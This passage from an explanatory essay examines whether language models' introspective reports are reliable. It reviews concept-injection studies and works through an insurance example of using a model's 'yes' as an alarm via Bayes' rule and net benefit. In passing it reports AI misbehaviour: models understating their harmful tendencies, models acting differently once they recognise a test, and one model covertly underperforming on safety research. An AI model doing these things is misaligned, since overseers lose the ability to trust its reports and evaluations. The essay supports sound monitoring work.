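Injection experiments avoid this problem because the text is the same with and without an injection. But every injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a model that detects only that something is unusual will appear to detect injections.

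Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials, in which they changed the prompt but did not alter the activations. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and had to mention it in every response, then gave the usual explanation of the experiment. The table shows how often two of the models claimed that someone had injected a thought, when their only other option was to say that nobody had.

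| Model | Nothing unusual | Real injection | Odd prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B also often reported injections when the prompt was odd but nothing had been injected. A fifth model, Qwen2.5-72B, almost never reported anything, even when there was an injection.

The researchers then let the models choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither. Llama 3.1 8B was close to guessing. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B called real injections "injection" 40.2% of the time and "manipulated prompt" 37.6%. For manipulated prompts, the figures were 17.3% and 27.7%. Leaving out the "neither" answers, it chose "injection" for 52% of the real injections and 38% of the manipulated prompts. It could tell the two apart slightly, but not well enough to rely on.

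This may show less than it appears to. If a prompt demands constant talk of apples and the only choices are "injected thought" and "nothing", then "injected thought" is a sensible answer. With three choices, the manipulation is visible in the prompt, so a model that misses it may just be misreading the prompt. Singh and colleagues also point out that a genuine monitor could represent a state without identifying its source.

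They had no access to the Claude models that Lindsey tested, and some of his results are hard to explain as a reaction to oddness. In one experiment, he put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he had also injected the matching concept into its earlier activations, it accepted the word as its own more often, so the extra disturbance made it less likely to report that something was wrong.

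A model that reacts to any oddity gives a deployer more false alarms. In the invented insurance example, 20 of the 29 "yes" replies (69%) were right. Suppose that 90 of the 900 undisturbed claims are odd in some harmless way, perhaps because the customer keeps returning to one grievance, and that the model answers "yes" to these as often as Gemma did to odd prompts. That adds about 43 false alarms, so only 20 of 72 "yes" replies (28%) are right, though the model is no worse at detecting real disturbances.

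### Detecting an anomaly without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts to find out whether models that detect an injection can also identify the injected concept. Llama 3.1 405B did best at layer 30, where it reported an injection in 31.7% of trials and named the right concept in 12.9%. So even at its best layer, it named the right concept in only about two-fifths of detections, although the grader accepted loosely related words.

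The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. For Qwen, "apple" may be a default answer, since the model gives it a 97% probability when asked only to name a word. That doesn't explain Llama's guesses, because Llama gives "apple" a probability of about 0.01%. Qwen's other wrong guesses also leaned toward concrete and pleasant things.

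Other experiments suggest that detection and naming work separately. Placing the concept word in the model's earlier reply helped both models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection, at every layer. Stopping the injection before Qwen began its answer hardly changed detection, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in the middle and later layers. Wrong guesses also came earlier, about 12 words into the answer, compared with about 15 to 43 words for right ones, depending on the layer. Qwen seems to detect the injection and give a stock word unless the injection eventually produces the right one.

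Sridharan's results agree with this. He asked models about one concept while injecting either that concept or a very different one. None of the 14 models leaned significantly more toward yes when the concepts matched.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who stopped the injection before asking their question. Their Qwen model could still pick the injected concept from a list better than chance. In a comment on Sridharan's post, a member of the team argues that a general bias toward yes could not produce this result, and points out that Sridharan left the injection running while the model answered. Lederman and Mahowald accept that a trace of the concept remains but doubt that the model recognizes it as an injected thought. The trace could simply make the right word more likely. Either way, some information about the content can remain in a model whose ordinary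 answers describe that content badly.

### A failed replication and a positive result

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 injection trials and no false alarms in 80 controls on the same large Llama model. It used Lindsey's strict standard, which counts a success only if the model detects the injection and identifies the right concept. Weak injections left the model's text normal, with no sign of the concept, while strong ones made it repeat the concept in broken sentences. The post tentatively attributes the ability to something in Anthropic's training.

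That conclusion goes further than the data. The experiment used only two concepts, "love" and "all caps", and a compressed version of the model. It covered layers 70 to 100, while Lederman and Mahowald found that detection peaked at layer 30 and was only 4.3% at layer 70, though they also counted detections where the model didn't name the concept correctly. The main experiment had 20 trials for each combination of concept, strength and prompt. Zero successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so the experiment could have missed a combination that sometimes works.

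Null results like this have misled people before. In *Same size, different mind*, bamdad reports initially finding no effect in any model tested, including one that other researchers had found to detect injections, because the injection strength was wrong. Once bamdad corrected it, the effect appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model tuned for code but not in the chat version of the same size.

Shiller reran existing experiments on a wide range of models and attributed much of the apparent success to other factors. Shiller still thinks definite conclusions are out of reach because outsiders can't directly test the most promising models. It seems fair that the burden is now on researchers with special access to show that their models are different. Lindsey's evidence for Claude is better than most of the evidence for open models, but outsiders can't run the new controls on Claude's activations.

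*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result from a different kind of test. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks that models must do without writing out any reasoning. In the first, a model predicts a particular word of the reply it would give to a prompt. In the second, it predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. In the third, it works out which of several similar questions led to one of its replies. In the fourth, it guesses a secret word from clues that it wrote itself.

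The researchers compared each model's predictions about itself with other models' predictions about it, and the self-predictions were generally more accurate (p = 0.021). GPT-5.2's predictions of its considered choices on the dilemmas were closer to those choices than its immediate answers were.

This is evidence of privileged access, at least compared with other models. It doesn't establish second-order computation, because a model could predict its answer by starting to work out that answer and reporting the result. One of the team's experiments supports this explanation. They trained a small Qwen model to begin its replies to certain prompts with arbitrary words. Afterward, it was better at answering questions about what its first word would be, although nobody had trained it on such questions.

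The result also applies only to specific replies to specific prompts, so it doesn't contradict Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models are poor at predicting their general tendencies. The models on Introspect-Bench predict future outputs, so their success is little evidence of whether a model can tell an insurance operator that something disturbed its last decision.

### Using the alarm without trusting the explanation

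If a model's "yes" identifies disturbed answers better than any other check that uses similar resources, the insurance operator can use it as an alarm. The operator still needs to know what causes the "yes", and can adapt most of the controls above to find out without access to activations.

| Possible reason for a correct "yes" | What the operator can do | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model agrees to any question of this kind | Ask a similar question, on the same claims, whose answer is always no | It says yes more often on disturbed claims to this question too |
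| Something in the claim gives it away | Train a simple classifier on the text of the claims | The classifier does as well as the model |
| The model reacts to anything odd | Include odd but harmless claims in the test | It says yes to those as well |

The alarm can still be useful despite these signs. If a classifier performs as well, the operator can use the classifier. If the model reacts to odd but harmless claims, the operator can count those reactions as false alarms and decide whether the remaining hits are worth the extra checks.

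The model's explanation of the alarm needs a separate test. The model might say, "Yes, the claimant's postcode affected my answer." The operator has measured how often "yes" is right, but can't infer from this whether the postcode was the cause. If they rerun the claim without the postcode and get the same decision, they might conclude that nothing was wrong, even though a planted instruction elsewhere in the file had caused the alarm. It would be better to check for every common kind of disturbance, whatever the model named.

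The operator can test whether the explanations add information by scoring them on claims where the cause is known and comparing their accuracy with that of always giving the same answer. If planted instructions cause 40% of the disturbances in the test, a model that always gives that cause will be right 40% of the time. Until the explanations beat that figure on new cases, the operator should act on the "yes" and treat the explanation as absent.

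## Checking that laboratory accuracy holds in deployment

Suppose the insurance operator has run these tests. On prepared claims with the test prompt, the model reports 20% of the disturbances, raises false alarms on 1% of ordinary claims and does better than a simple classifier. In daily use, the disturbances, the prompt and the consequences of a "yes" are all different, and any of these differences can change the rates.

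| What changes in use | Possible effect | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances arise naturally | Fewer hits, if planted disturbances are stronger or easier to put into words | Find real claims where an irrelevant detail changed the decision, and measure hits on those |
| Nobody announces a test | Fewer hits, and sometimes more false alarms | Ask the deployed question, without explanation, in the middle of ordinary work |
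| Disturbances are rarer | Both rates may hold, but a larger share of the "yes" replies are false alarms | Count the "yes" replies in a random sample of live claims |
| The system prompt and persona differ | Hits and false alarms rise or fall together, if the model becomes more or less ready to say yes | Run the same test claims with and without the deployed prompt |
| The model has a stake in the answer | Fewer hits on the cases that reflect badly on it | Score serious cases separately, and ask the same question about another assistant |

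An operator can calculate an upper limit on the false alarm rate in live use without knowing which claims were disturbed. If the model's answer is "yes" for 2.9% of live claims and at least 90% of claims are undisturbed, the false alarm rate is at most about 3.2%, even if every "yes" is wrong.

Measuring the hit rate takes more work. The operator can take real claims, remove a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's postcode, and run both versions several times. If the decision consistently differs between the two versions, the detail affected it, and the operator can use the original claim as a trial in which the state is present.

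Invented claims may be a poor substitute for real ones. Blandfort and Pawar had a model write new scenarios from a description of an evaluation, then tried to use other models' behavior in those scenarios to predict their behavior on the evaluation itself. The rates of the behavior in the two sets correlated at only +0.14. Letting the writing model see the real test items didn't help (+0.11). The experiment measured behavior, not the accuracy of self-reports, but an operator who tests on invented claims also assumes that they resemble real ones.

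### Which internal states a model can report

Planted and natural states may also differ in whether the model can put them into words. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published evidence that only a small part of a model's processing is available for report. For *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they looked for activation patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later on. At each layer ℓ they computed

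J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) stands for the activations at that layer and h(final) for those at the last layer, from which the model picks its next word. J therefore describes how a small change at layer ℓ carries through to the output. The researchers averaged over positions in the text and over a thousand prompts, to find patterns that tend to produce a word in general and not just in one context. Combining J with the model's output weights gives one pattern per word in its vocabulary.

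In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of these patterns were typically active at once, and they accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. To test whether the model's reports depend on these patterns, the researchers built concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into its reportable patterns and a remainder, which held about 93% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. Swapping in the reportable part of another item's vector put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder scaled to the same size. In a version of the injected-thought test, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

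Processing outside the reportable patterns can still control what the model does. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the model's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, wrote fluent Spanish. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation that reproduces a small example on an open model, describes these as two routes for using the same fact.

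Asking a question can also make information reportable that wasn't before. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no number patterns appeared. They appeared when the researchers asked how long the lines were, and the model answered correctly. A correct answer to a later question therefore doesn't show that the information was in reportable form when the model acted.

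Suppose a customer's postcode influences a claim decision through an association that never becomes reportable. If the operator asks whether the postcode mattered, the model may answer no, or it may reprocess the claim and generate a plausible account of the postcode's influence. Neither answer comes from the process that produced the decision. Concept injection could overstate how accurately a model reports such states, because experimenters make the vectors from prompts that name a concept, which gives each vector a reportable part that a natural disturbance may lack.

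A simple yes-or-no alarm might still work. The researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage and asked the model whether the language changed partway through. It correctly said yes even after they swapped its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". So a yes-or-no answer can draw on processing that the model would describe wrongly, much as the Qwen and Llama models detected injections that they couldn't name. The method covers only concepts that match a single token. An operator should expect fewer detections of states outside the reportable patterns, and should ignore the model's explanations of those states until a test shows that the explanations are accurate.

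Results from the same technique are a reason to make tests look like ordinary work. During some evaluations of harmful behavior, the researchers found patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests the model had recognized the test. Removing those patterns sometimes brought out harmful behavior that had not appeared before. A model may therefore act differently in a test even when nobody tells it that it is being tested.

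### Reports in one conversation, behavior in another

Evaluators often ask a model about itself and observe its behavior in the same conversation, so the model can see its earlier answers when it acts. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, measured how much this matters by giving 11 frontier models four tasks: a card game involving risk, a test of whether the model gives in to social pressure, a test of honesty about its confidence, and a word-sorting test of implicit bias.

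Their questions followed the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological framework for asking about one specific action in one setting, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this game. They ran each model under 54 combinations of randomness settings, system prompts and question variants, and checked whether its reports correlated with its behavior. They did this once with the questions and the task in the same conversation and once in separate conversations. All the figures in the table are correlations.

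| Task | Report with behavior, same conversation | Report with behavior, separate conversations | Reports across the two set-ups | Behavior across the two set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Giving in to pressure | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

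The link between the models' self-reports about giving in to pressure and their actual behavior disappeared when the two were measured in separate conversations. The last two columns show that the models described themselves in much the same way in both set-ups but behaved differently when the questions were no longer in view. The questions had influenced the behavior they were supposed to predict. In Qwen 235B, behavior in the two set-ups correlated at −0.96, so the conditions in which it gave in most in one set-up were those in which it gave in least in the other.

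Self-reports about implicit bias have a different problem. Their relationship to the model's answers held up well across conversations, but it was negative. When a model reported a stronger intention to avoid bias, its answers were more stereotyped. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. An operator who took the stated intention as reassurance would be misled in both set-ups.

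Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall when the conversations were separate. Qwen 235B had the second-best score in a shared conversation, +0.72, but scored −0.14 in separate ones. A buyer who compared the models using only shared conversations would have ranked it near the top.

Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate conversations for tests that are meant to predict deployment. This suits an operator who asks a model in advance whether an angry customer would sway it. But the operator's alarm question comes after the decision, in the same conversation, so the test should keep that order. Very general questions don't seem worth testing in either set-up, because scores on the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits, had almost no relationship with behavior even in a shared conversation.

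### Personas, prompts and the model's own name

Companies often give a deployed model a persona, such as a patient claims adviser. Kocielnik and colleagues tried 30 persona descriptions to see whether a stable identity would make models' self-reports match their behavior again across conversations. The reports became more consistent in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but none of the nine models that had lacked a clearly positive correlation between reports and behavior gained one. For honesty, the correlation fell from +0.53 to +0.38. A persona can therefore make self-reports more consistent without making them more accurate, and an operator who checks only whether the model gives the same answer each time will not detect the inaccuracy.

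A persona can also change the behavior the model is supposed to report. *The Artificial Self* describes experiments in which telling an AI system to adopt a different identity, such as a persona or a whole model family, could change its actions as much as giving it different goals.

Chat software wraps each message in a template that marks who is speaking, and this formatting affects how a model talks about itself. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, compared eight open models with and without this template. The models produced more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and less language such as "I feel" when the template was present. A template that encourages disclaimers could also make a model more likely to deny an internal state, which would lower both hits and false alarms. Maczan didn't measure this, so a researcher who tests a model on raw text should repeat the test with the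 template.

Some of a model's accurate statements about itself come directly from its prompt. In December 2026, Variengien asked recent Claude and OpenAI models, without a system prompt, which model they were (*LLMs don't know who they are*, 2026). They identified their family but not their version or tier, such as Haiku or Opus. In an ordinary chat product, the system prompt supplies this information, so the same model answers correctly.

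The models also judged their own abilities poorly. Variengien asked them to estimate their score on an index that Epoch AI, a research organization, uses to compare models. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates. Letting models search the web and test themselves by writing code barely changed their estimates, and most of that change came from models working out when their training data ended and assuming they must have been released after that date.

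Variengien describes these experiments as quick, but they fit with earlier work. Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, concluded that a lack of awareness of their own capabilities holds current agents back. Variengien suggests that models may base their beliefs about themselves more on training text about older models than on their own behavior. If so, those beliefs will be most out of date just after a large improvement, when an operator is most likely to ask what the new model can do. One check is to put a different model's name in the system prompt. If the model's estimate of its ability changes with the name while its measured performance stays the same, the estimate contains little information about the model itself.

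### Failures in the cases that matter most

An average hit rate can also be misleading if the model misses some kinds of cases more often than others. In selective failure, reports are least accurate where a mistake does the most harm. For example, models in the experiment by Hao and colleagues disclosed hateful planted reasons much less often than mild ones.

Blandfort and Pawar found a similar pattern in predictions of behavior. On PropensityBench, which tests whether models misuse tools under pressure, models underestimated their own rate of harmful behavior by an average of 42 percentage points. Many said they would not behave harmfully in any situation. Even when the models could see the exact test items, their answers about themselves had a correlation of only +0.06 with their behavior, compared with +0.43 for their answers about capable AI agents in general. The models had useful information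 about which situations were risky, but their answers about themselves mostly didn't reflect it.

It isn't clear whether this is ignorance or misreporting. Blandfort and Pawar also tried a method from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which the respondent says how many items on a list are true without saying which. It revealed nothing more where direct questions had failed. Either way, a denial gives the operator the weakest evidence in the cases where it would be most reassuring.

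A model's work can also fail selectively. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that one of the company's models did worse work on some safety research, and its output did not disclose this.

Suppose 100 insurance claims are disturbed. In 90 of them, an irrelevant detail leads to a small error that costs $50 per claim. In the other 10, a planted instruction leads to a fraudulent payment of $5,000 per claim. If the model reports 19 of the small errors and one of the frauds, its hit rate is 20%, but the reported cases account for only $5,950 of the $54,500 total loss, or 11%. An operator who assumes the reports cover a fifth of the losses overestimates their value by more than 80%.

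One hit in 10 also gives too imprecise an estimate, since the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 40%. If serious cases are rare, the operator has to plant extra ones and score them separately. It also makes sense to test several close variants of each. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity’s First Exam* that the top five models solved 96% to 98% of simple tasks on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on a measure requiring consistent success across close variants. Those were ordinary tasks, but a self-report that is accurate for one version of a fraud may likewise be wrong for the next.

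Sometimes the operator can avoid asking for an admission. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses a game in which a model can delegate a question instead of answering it, so its choices show whether it is using its internal confidence. An insurance model could be allowed to refer a claim to a person without giving a reason. The operator would then measure how often the model refers disturbed and undisturbed claims, just as it would measure how often the model answers "yes".

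### When evidence carries over

Results from one model sometimes predict another model well. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the average behavior of other models predicted which situations would lead a given model to exploit flaws in its grading, with a correlation of +0.89. On one agent evaluation, it was −0.09. So whether two models are similar depends on the behavior, and can't be established from their size or release date alone. The type of state matters too. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* reports that models' ability to judge their own knowledge differs between factual and reasoning questions, and between multiple-choice and short-answer formats. Part of the difference comes from each model's threshold for acting on its confidence.

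A deployer can reasonably apply an existing hit rate or false alarm rate to a new model, prompt or type of state only after a small test in the new setting gives a compatible result, and then only to the kinds of cases tested. Before such a test, the deployer should treat the model's self-reports in the new setting as absent.

The test should use the exact model version, system prompt and question that will be used in deployment. If 100 undisturbed claims produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. If the operator can tolerate only 1%, the test needs about 300 such claims. If the model reports 20 of 100 disturbed claims, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate is about 13% to 29%. The operator should check that the alarm would still be useful at 13%.

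An operator needs less evidence to distrust a model's self-reports than to trust them. If a related model hides its serious errors, that is reason enough not to rely on the new model's denials until it has been tested on such errors. This caution may be unnecessary, since changing only the prompt made one Qwen model far better at reporting injections. But waiting usually leaves a useful report unused for a while, whereas trusting too early could let a run of fraudulent payments go unchecked.

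The insurance operator should keep the labeled test claims, including the serious ones, to make the test easy to repeat after an update. If the office starts handling a new kind of claim or learns of a new kind of fraud, the old test won't cover it, so the operator has to add new claims.

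## Working out how far to trust a single report

Suppose the insurance operator's test results do hold for live claims. The operator asks whether anything unusual affected the decision on a claim, and the model answers yes. The tests measured how often the model answers yes when something has gone wrong, but the operator wants to know how likely it is that something has gone wrong when the model answers yes. These two figures can be very different when disturbances are rare.

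Suppose the model reported 20% of the disturbances in the tests and raised no false alarms on 100 undisturbed claims. Lindsey measured these rates for Claude Opus 4.1 with injected concepts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, but nobody has measured them for insurance claims. Suppose also that something disturbs 1% of live claims.

### What zero false alarms can show

If the false alarm rate were zero, every "yes" would be true. But 100 trials without a false alarm are weak evidence that the rate is zero. A model that raises a false alarm on 1% of undisturbed claims will raise none on 100 such claims more than a third of the time.

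To find the highest false alarm rate F that is still plausible after n clean trials, look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so F ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a model makes no errors in 100 trials, the upper end of the 95% interval for its error rate is about 3%. Ferrara applies this limit to a model trained to detect changes to its activations. The model made no errors in 100 pairs of runs, which shows only that its error rate is probably below 3%.

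The calculations below use 3%, the most pessimistic rate that the operator's tests leave plausible.

### Bayes' rule in counts

Out of 10,000 claims, 100 are disturbed, and the model answers yes for 20 of them. The other 9,900 are undisturbed, and at a 3% false alarm rate the model answers yes for 297.

| | Disturbed | Undisturbed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says yes | 20 | 297 | 317 |
| Model says no | 80 | 9,603 | 9,683 |
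| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

So 20 of the 317 "yes" replies are true, or 6.3%. Of the 9,683 claims that get a "no", 80 are disturbed, or 0.83%. The operator's initial estimate was 1%, so a "yes" makes a disturbance about six times as likely, though still improbable, and a "no" hardly changes the estimate.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule then says

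odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a reply is the rate at which the model gives it when the state is present, divided by the rate when the state is absent. For a "yes" this is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, 0.20/0.03, or about 6.7. For a "no" it is 0.80/0.97, or about 0.82. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 6.7 gives 6.7 to 99, which is a probability of 6.3% again.

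Both methods are worth knowing, because people make different mistakes with each. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) gave 329 students problems of this kind about a virus test. With counts, 36.2% correctly worked out what one positive result meant, compared with 21.6% with odds. For two positive results in a row, 10.6% were correct with odds and 4.9% with counts. Most students got the answer wrong with either method, so an operator should do the calculation once and give reviewers the result.

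When there are few control trials, a "yes" may be weaker evidence than a high hit rate suggests. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports layer-30 hit rates of 53.9% for Qwen and 31.7% for Llama, both well above the 20% in the insurance example. But Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama only 50, so their false alarm rates could plausibly be as high as 10% and 6%. At those rates, a "yes" from either model has a likelihood ratio of just over 5, lower than the 6.7 in the insurance example.

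### The base rate

With the model and its error rates unchanged, the meaning of a report depends heavily on how common the state is.

| Share of claims disturbed | Probability of a disturbance after "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 45% |
| 10% | 43% | 8.4% |
| 1% | 6.3% | 0.83% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.08% |

Experimenters often create the state in about half of their trials, so the top row shows what a laboratory would see. If an operator reads that 87% of a model's "yes" replies were right and expects the same on live claims, that estimate will be too high by a factor of about 14 if 1% of claims are disturbed. The hit and false alarm rates are the figures to carry over from the test, because the share of "yes" replies that were right depends on the laboratory's base rate.

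The operator should also use the base rate for the kind of claim being checked. If 5% of claims from a new sales channel are disturbed, a "yes" on one of those claims means a 26% chance of a disturbance. The operator needs some evidence that the model's error rates are similar for that channel, but using the more specific base rate is the easiest way to learn more from a weak report.

### The action threshold

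Whether 6.3% is high enough to act on depends on the action. Suppose a careful manual check costs $50 and, if the decision was disturbed, prevents a loss of $1,000. Checking an undisturbed claim wastes $50. Failing to check a disturbed claim costs $950, which is the $1,000 loss minus the $50 that the operator saved. If p is the probability of a disturbance, checking is better when

p × (cost of a missed action) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless action)

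The two sides are equal at the action threshold:

p* = cost of a needless action / (cost of a needless action + cost of a missed action)

The threshold probability for acting here is 50/(50 + 950), or 5%. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this threshold in 1975 for decisions about treatment. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) gives it as 1/(r + 1), where r is the loss from a missed action divided by the loss from a needless one. Here r is 950/50, or 19.

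The $1,000 has to be what a check actually saves when there is a disturbance. If checkers spot only half of the disturbances, that saving averages $500 and the threshold doubles to 10%. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) makes the same point about a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of patients an equally harmful side effect. The drug is worth taking if a patient's risk of a heart attack is 10% or more. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

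Many harms are hard to put in dollars, such as the harm to a customer whose claim the company wrongly refuses. Nixon and colleagues instead use the probability p to calculate how many times worse a missed action would have to be than a needless one to justify acting, which is (1 − p)/p. In one of their cases, a healthy woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and her chance of developing an infection is about 6%. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her would be at least 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They judge that it wouldn't be, and recommend waiting. After a "yes" in the insurance example, the operator needs a similar ratio, about 15, to justify acting.

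### When a report can change the decision

The probability of a disturbance is 6.3% after a "yes" and 0.83% after a "no". If the operator's threshold for checking the claim is 10%, both probabilities are too low to justify a check, and if it is 0.5%, both are high enough. The report affects the decision only when the threshold lies between 0.83% and 6.3%. Outside that range the operator should treat the report as absent, even if the model has real access to its states and its reports are better than chance.

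Doctors apply the same standard to medical tests. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence how the doctor manages the patient.

If a check costs $50, probabilities of 0.83% and 6.3% correspond to break-even preventable losses of about $6,050 and $790 per disturbed claim. Without any report, the probability is 1%, so checking every claim is worthwhile if the loss is above $5,000, and checking none is better if it is below that. The reply that raises the probability to 6.3% therefore changes the decision when the loss is between about $790 and $5,000, and the reply that lowers it to 0.83% changes the decision when the loss is between $5,000 and about $6,050.

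| Loss that a check prevents | Best policy without the report | Best policy with it | Which reply matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $6,050 | Check everything | Check everything | Neither |
| $5,000 to $6,050 | Check everything | Skip claims with a "no" | "No" |
| $790 to $5,000 | Check nothing | Check claims with a "yes" | "Yes" |
| Under $790 | Check nothing | Check nothing | Neither |

A "yes" is useful over a fairly wide range of losses. The range for a "no" is narrow because a model that misses 80% of disturbances gives the operator very little reason to skip a check that would otherwise be worthwhile. An operator who can't put a number on each loss can still use the table by estimating the ratio between them. The report can affect the decision only if a missed disturbance is between 15 and 120 times as bad as a needless check.

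All of these limits change with the base rate. If only 0.1% of claims were disturbed, the report would matter for losses between about $7,500 and $60,600, and the $5,000 frauds from the earlier example would no longer justify acting on a "yes".

### Net benefit

The range shows whether a report is worth using. To find out how much it is worth, and to compare it with other policies, the operator can calculate its net benefit. Vickers and a colleague, Elena Elkin, introduced this measure for medical tests in 2006:

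net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of disturbed claims that the operator checks (true positives), FP is the number of undisturbed claims that the operator checks (false positives), n is the total number of claims, and p is now the action threshold. The factor p/(1 − p) weights each needless check relative to a useful one. At a threshold of 5%, the factor is 1/19, because catching one disturbed claim is worth 19 needless checks. Checking nothing always has a net benefit of zero.

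The next table shows net benefit multiplied by 10,000, which is the number of disturbed claims caught per 10,000 claims, minus a penalty for needless checks.

| Loss that a check prevents | Action threshold | Check only "yes" claims | Check everything | Check nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.5% | 18.5 | 50.3 | 0 |
| $5,000 | 1% | 17.0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1,000 | 5% | 4.4 | −421 | 0 |
| $500 | 10% | −13.0 | −1,000 | 0 |

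At a 5% threshold, acting on a "yes" has a net benefit of 4.4 (20 true alarms minus 297/19 for the false ones), which beats both ignoring the model and checking everything. The operator spends $15,850 on 317 checks and prevents $20,000 of losses. At a 10% threshold, the same checks prevent only $10,000 of losses, so the operator would do better to ignore the model. At 0.5%, acting on the report has a positive net benefit, but checking everything is better. An operator who compares a report only with doing nothing will miss this.

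The report is most valuable when the threshold equals the base rate. At that point the operator would do equally well checking every claim or none, so even weak evidence helps. With losses of $5,000 each, checking the "yes" claims saves about $84,000 per 10,000 claims.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, which helps when the costs are uncertain. An operator who thinks a missed disturbance costs between $1,000 and $3,000 doesn't need an exact figure, because acting on a "yes" is the best of the three policies across that whole range.

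Good detection scores don't guarantee a net benefit. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors that raise an alarm when a robot arm seems about to fail at a task. The researchers saved the state of each simulated run at regular points, then restarted it from each point many times to compare what happened with and without an intervention. The monitors came out ahead on conventional measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. But when the researchers compared stopping and resetting the robot at each alarm with never intervening, the monitors provided no net benefit in any of the 15 comparisons.

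Stopping a doomed run early saves only the time the robot would have wasted before the run timed out, while stopping a good run requires a reset and a whole new attempt. Even a detector that recognized every failure at once would save time overall only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of the successful runs. With one monitor that the researchers had tuned to a 5% false alarm rate, each completed task took more time than with no monitor.

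The response to the alarm matters as well. For one robot policy in the study, 14 of 66 failed runs passed through a point where the robot still had a reasonable chance of succeeding if it carried on. Adding a scripted recovery move raised that number to 34, although the same script made things worse in other settings. An insurance operator whose model gives weak alarms may gain more from a cheaper or more effective check than from a better model.

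### What more testing buys

The 6.3% is low partly because the operator ran only 100 control trials. More control trials without a false alarm would lower the plausible false alarm rate, making a "yes" stronger evidence.

| Control trials with no false alarms | Upper bound on false alarms | Probability of a disturbance after "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6.3% | 0.83% |
| 300 | 1% | 17% | 0.81% |
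| 1,000 | 0.3% | 40% | 0.80% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 67% | 0.80% |

With 3,000 clean control trials, a "yes" would justify a $50 check for any preventable loss above about $75. Those trials would barely change the value of a "no", which is weak evidence because the model misses 80% of disturbances. If the hit rate were 90% and the false alarm rate 3%, a "no" would lower the probability of a disturbance from 1% to about 0.1%.

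If 15 of the 3,000 trials instead produce false alarms, the best estimate of the false-alarm rate is 0.5%, and a "yes" means about a 29% chance of a disturbance. That is less than 67%, but the operator has a measured rate instead of a bound.

The operator can work out in advance how many trials a given action calls for. Acting on a "yes" pays off if the false alarm rate is below

F* = hit rate × (odds of the state before the report) / (odds at the action threshold)

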